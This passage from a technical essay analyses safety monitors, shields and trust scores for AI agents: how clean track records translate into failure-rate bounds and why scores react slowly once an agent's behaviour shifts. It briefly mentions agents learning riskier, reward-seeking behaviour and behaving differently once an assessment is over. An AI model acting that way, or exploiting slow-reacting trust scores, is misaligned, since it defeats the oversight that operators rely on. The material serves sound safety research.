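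Some safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider its action, whatever the forecast. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate computers, and concludes from the guardrail's failures that it also depends on the quality of its reasoning and its safety rules.

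### When a forecast can save computation

A shield accounts for every action the agent could take, so a wrong forecast cannot affect its guarantee. Forecasting is useful when an intervention takes time. If a stop command takes one step to reach the robot's motors, the monitor can prevent an approach to Edge but not a probe there. A worst-case planner must block every approach because the robot might probe. A forecaster can allow an approach early in the robot's context, when the robot is predicted to retreat. This permits more harmless trips but makes safety depend on the robot's policy.

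A forecast can save time without weakening the guarantee if it only determines the order in which the monitor checks actions. The shield by Könighofer and colleagues uses the time before the next decision to assess every action that will be available. A predictor could let it assess the most likely action first. If the agent chose a different action, the shield would still have to check it before allowing it, and the agent would have to wait or use a safe fallback until the result was ready.

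Software engineers already use forecasts in a similar way to make agents faster. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster model to guess the agent's next action and start work on it early, keeping the result only if the agent then chooses the same action. The guesses were right up to 55 per cent of the time and reduced waiting by up to 20 per cent.

Running predicted tool calls early is safe only if they have no outside effects. *Speculate While You Reason* assumes that speculative tool calls leave the environment unchanged, and *Speculate with Memory* (2026) excludes actions that write data irreversibly. The system cannot recall an email it has sent on a wrong guess. Even fetching a web page can leak information if the address contains confidential data, so speculative calls need the same permission checks as ordinary ones.

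A monitor loses its guarantee if it skips checks on actions that are forecast to be unlikely. A monitor that analysed only actions with a forecast probability above 1 per cent would never examine probing for the early robot. If it let unexamined actions through, the later robot's first probe would reach the motors unchecked. But a forecast can safely add restrictions, such as making the robot slow down near Edge or call a person sooner, as long as the shield still checks every resulting command and the robot always has a permitted action left.

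## Trust scores and track records

A company might let an agent send emails without review once its trust score is good enough, for example after 300 harmless emails. Relying on the score assumes that the agent's failure rate stays the same, though it doesn't require predicting the agent's next action. A change in the agent's context can raise the failure rate before the record contains any sign of it.

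### From a clean record to a number

Suppose an agent fails each task with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. It then completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still 5 per cent is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A record of 300 clean tasks therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 1 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact formula for records that contain failures. One failure in 300 tasks raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and three raise it to about 2.6 per cent.

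A trust score can also be a single estimate instead of a limit. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, Bayes' theorem gives an average estimate of

(f + 1)/(n + 2)

after f failures in n tasks. This is a Beta score, named after the distribution that describes the remaining uncertainty about p. After 300 clean tasks it is 1/302, or 0.33 per cent.

Some trust scores rate an agent's qualities without estimating how likely it is to fail. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten weighted scores, for qualities such as planning, memory and security, into a total between 0 and 100. If the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower, the total cannot exceed 30, so high scores elsewhere can't hide a critical weakness. With equal weights, an agent with a security score of 30 and full marks elsewhere would get 93, while one with a security score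 of 29 would get 30.

### What the 3/n rule assumes

The rule assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability figure is always specific to a particular pattern of use. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A user with nine questions in ten like those in the first set could expect about 87 per cent correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 59 per cent.

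Zhao also cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. If a change in behaviour makes the conditions for such a fault a thousand times as common, the fault will cause a failure about every five years.

The rule also assumes that the outcomes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to badly misplaced confidence. Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks in ten sessions, and a habit it picks up early in each session determines every later outcome in that session. The record then contains only ten independent observations, and the limit is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

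Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, replace the constant failure rate with one that depends on a hidden state of the session. The state changes from task to task with fixed probabilities, and they infer it from the successes and failures. Their tests with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four data sets suggest that treating the tasks in a session as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident.

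A hidden-state model can react quickly. Suppose a careful agent fails 0.1 per cent of its tasks, a careless one fails 5 per cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent is currently careless. A single failure raises that chance to about 50 per cent and the predicted failure rate from 0.2 to about 2.6 per cent. After 300 clean tasks and one failure, the Beta score would be only 0.66 per cent. But the hidden-state model needs an estimate of how often a careless agent fails, and a record in which the agent was always careful can't provide one.

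Engineers can also go wrong by choosing when to stop counting. An agent that fails 1.5 per cent of its tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of completing a given 300 without a failure. But if the engineers restart the count after each failure, the agent will complete 300 in a row after about 6,100 tasks on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of meeting a failure that testing has not revealed. The limit stays valid whenever testing stops, but it requires all the inputs to come independently from the same distribution.

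### How slowly a good record reacts

Suppose that after 300 clean tasks something in the agent's context raises its true failure rate to 5 per cent. After m further tasks, the expected Beta score is

(1 + 0.05m)/(302 + m).

The score passes 1 per cent only after about 51 tasks and an average of 2.5 failures. In any single run, it can't pass 1 per cent before the third failure, because two failures give a score of at most 3/304. If each failure is a leaked file, the company loses three files before the score exceeds a 1 per cent limit.

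The longer an agent's clean record, the more slowly its score reacts to failures. After 3,000 clean tasks, it takes about 726 further tasks and 36 failures for the expected score to pass the same limit. The agents with the longest clean records, which would normally get the most freedom, can therefore do the most damage before their scores change much. At the ledge, where even one failure is too many, a robot that falls on its first visit after 300 clean ones has a score of 2/303, still well below 1 per cent.

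An agent given more freedom may also be checked less often, which makes the score respond even more slowly. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that the more capable models made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer costly checks on a partner with a good record. If a monitor checked only a quarter of the tasks and left the rest out of the record, it would need about 204 tasks, with about 10 failures, to reach the 51 checked tasks. If it instead counted unchecked tasks as successes, the expected score would pass 1 per cent only after about 808 tasks and 40 failures.

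In the same study, trust returned more slowly after a failure than it had formed, and clustered failures reduced it more than the same number spread out. But three failures in the last ten tasks affect a Beta score the same way as three scattered over a year, although the cluster is much stronger evidence that something has changed.

### Forgetting old evidence

One remedy is to give old tasks less weight. Suppose the monitor multiplies its counts of tasks and failures by 0.99 before it adds each new task. The total weight of the record then never exceeds that of 100 new tasks. If an agent completes 300 clean tasks and then starts failing 5 per cent of the time, its expected score passes 2 per cent after 22 more tasks. With a score that weights all tasks equally, this takes about 168.

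Discounting makes the score less precise. The discounted score can't fall below 1/102, or about 1 per cent, however long the clean record, so it can never support a claim of one failure in 1,000. For an unchanged agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, it also varies more, typically by about 0.7 percentage points around its average, compared with about 0.1 for a score based on 10,000 equally weighted tasks.

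Discounting older evidence also assumes that recent evidence is the most relevant. If a retrieved memory brings back an old habit, the monitor may already have discarded most of its evidence about that habit.

### Starting again in each context

Engineers can also keep a separate score for each kind of context and start a new one when the kind changes. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a reliability model for safety-relevant machine learning that uses a separate failure probability for each situation. This prevents unjustified trust from carrying over between contexts, but each new score needs its own evidence. A new Beta estimate of the failure probability starts at 1/2 and takes 98 clean tasks to reach 1 per cent. Bringing the 95 per cent upper limit down to 1 per cent takes 299 clean tasks, or 5,980 across twenty kinds of context. If the record restarts every session and a session lasts 50 tasks,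 that limit never falls below 5.8 per cent.

Someone also has to decide when a context counts as a new kind. A log can show that a memory, a tool or another agent's record has arrived, so engineers can reset the trust score before the agent uses the new item. The log doesn't show changes that come from what the agent infers from ordinary experience. Change detection can trigger a reset for these, but only after the agent's behaviour has changed.

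### What the record belongs to

Suppose one robot has made 300 clean visits to Edge, and a second robot with the same weights has just received records of successful probes. If the visits are credited to the weights, the second robot inherits the good score, even though no robot with those records was tested in the visits. If they are credited to the weights and the current context together, no robot can build up a track record, because the context changes at every step.

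Engineers normally choose something in between. Zhao counts the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters and request routing as part of the assessed service. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a "scope fingerprint" to each qualification of an agent. It records items including the model, the tool versions, the data and the checker that judged the results. The fingerprint has no separate entry for the history an agent has accumulated since it qualified, although a snapshot of the data could include some of it.

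A trust score can be tied to an agent's weights and instructions alone if every task starts from the same context. A record of 300 clean tasks then describes an agent that began each task in the same state. But the agent loses most of the benefit of in-context learning, because it can't carry lessons from one task to the next.

A less drastic solution is to count whole runs. Suppose an agent starts every run from the same context and works through 50 tasks, keeping the earlier ones in its history. If 300 such runs contain no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of future runs will contain one. This holds even if the agent's behaviour changes halfway through every run, as long as the runs are independent and future tasks come from the same source. However, collecting the evidence takes 15,000 tasks, and the bound does not cover a fifty-first task in the same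 context.

Comparing an agent's results before and after a change also needs care, because an unchanged agent doesn't repeat its results exactly. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The median share of tasks that changed between pass and fail was 13 per cent, both when researchers swapped the harness and when they reran the same agent.

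### What safe operation in the past can support

Some safety requirements are so strict that no track record could show a system meets them. Civil aviation rules translate into a catastrophic failure probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take about three billion failure-free hours. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument that a system could fall short of such "ultra-high" requirements and still pass every practical test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving system causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver would take 275 million miles without a death.

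Bishop and colleagues instead calculate how much longer a system can operate before the risk of a first accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this period the confidence horizon. The calculation starts with P, the engineers' confidence before operation that the system has no dangerous fault. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The probability of no accident during a future period k times as long as the past one is then

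R = [P + (1 − P) · x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) · x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which gives R = 0.94. After one year without an accident, a fleet of constant size would have at least a 94 per cent chance of five more years without one.

Most of this confidence comes from P. If P is zero, the smallest possible R is also zero, however long the clean record. P must be about 0.82 for 95 per cent confidence in a future period as long as the past one, and about 0.93 for a period ten times as long. The horizon also depends on the amount of operation, so it covers less calendar time when use grows. If new vehicles join a fleet at a constant rate, the first year supports about 1.45 further years instead of five. An agent that keeps gaining users would have the same problem.

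The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident destroys all the confidence gained. But part of the calculation can still hold after an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose P is the engineers' confidence that a shield's premises hold for every policy. If they hold, the shield will also prevent failures under the new behaviour, so the probability of no failure is still at least P. The value x no longer applies, because it described faulty systems under the old behaviour.

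Bishop and colleagues think it plausible to be highly confident that a safety monitor has no faults when the vehicle does limited tasks in a controlled place, such as a mine, but not when it drives in ordinary traffic. They also point out that engineers can't measure a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it guards.

A system can also improve during operation, because accidents and near misses reveal faults that developers can remove. If developers have some chance of removing the cause after each such event, the expected number of accidents over the system's life is limited. Bishop and colleagues caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate rather than steadily fall. Learning in context can't be relied on to make an agent safer either, because the agent can learn to earn more reward by taking more risks, as the ledge robot did.

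### Carrying a record across a change

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, consider this too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. Their method gives the old record some weight if engineers have a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. Removing a known defect could justify such confidence. So could adding an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only in some of the situations where the old one failed.

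The old evidence is worth much less than the new. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, dangerous situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the engineers are 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. A record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios then counts for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence in the required safety level from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, and more winter driving would add little.

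An extremely long clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues set a target of one failure in 100 million miles and calculate how many clean miles the new version needs. At first, more clean miles from the old version reduce this number. Once the old record reaches several hundred million miles, the number starts to rise again and eventually grows without limit. This happens because the engineers' stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is much worse. A very long clean record makes an almost perfect old version more likely, so the worst-case calculation gives more weight to that possibility.

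After an agent's context changes, an added filter can provide a reason to believe that the agent is no worse, but good earlier behaviour alone cannot. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives risk limits from agents' clean records, but warns that these limits depend on assumptions about carrying evidence over to new conditions, and that audits do not test those assumptions. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that a completed assessment cannot bound later behaviour if that behaviour may depend on the assessment being over.

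### Letting the score choose between safe filters

A trust score does less harm when it only sets how cautious a safety filter is, not whether the agent needs one. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) use a confidence score this way, with high confidence selecting a permissive filter and low confidence a conservative one. The score can be of any kind, so it could come from a track record.

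The method needs a family of filters that execute an action only if it passes a shared safety check. By the general filter theorem, any such action leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the next filter can take over safely. A filter with a different check could leave the machine in a state from which the next filter's fallback no longer works. The proof doesn't depend on how the score chooses between filters, so the system stays safe even if the score is wrong or random, as long as the filters' assumptions about the environment hold.

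In the experiments, the filters limit how fast a racing car may use up its clearance h, the distance it would keep from the track boundary during its best emergency stop. After each step, the clearance must be at least (1 − γ) · h. The trust score sets γ between 0.08 for no trust and 0.55 for full trust. If the clearance is 2 metres, the most conservative filter lets it shrink to 1.84 metres in one step and the most permissive to 0.9 metres, but neither lets it reach zero.

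Borquez and Fisac tested this only in simulation, on F1TENTH, a benchmark for small autonomous racing cars. They trained the driving policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on three tracks with sharper corners, including right turns. The filter's model used a friction coefficient of 1.05. In half the tests, they lowered the simulated friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model, so its safety guarantee no longer applied. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition.

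| Method | Crashes, assumptions hold | Lap time | Crashes, assumptions fail | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Always conservative | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10, plus 2 timeouts | 31.9 s |
| Chosen by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

While the assumptions held, all the filters prevented crashes, as the theorem predicts, and the confidence score affected only speed. On the slippery track, both the conservative filter and the one chosen by confidence prevented crashes, and the latter was half a second faster per lap. Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary. By the 3/n rule, 60 laps without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of almost 5 per cent per lap, even if the laps are independent.

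The result on the slippery track also depended on a coincidence. The confidence score came from a network trained to reconstruct the policy's training observations, and it fell when the reconstruction was poor. The network could not detect friction. Confidence dropped at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low friction happened to make the filter's model wrong at those same corners. If a familiar corner had become slippery, confidence could have stayed high and selected the permissive filter.

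The same can happen with a track record. Suppose the ledge robot has two filters that both block probing, but the conservative one keeps it at Back while the permissive one lets it approach Edge. After 300 clean visits, a high score selects the permissive filter. If the robot then learns to probe, the filter still makes it retreat, and the outdated score causes no fall. But if the robot arrives with its first heavy crate and slips while retreating, the filter's model is wrong. The robot was at the edge partly because of a score based on 300 visits without a crate.
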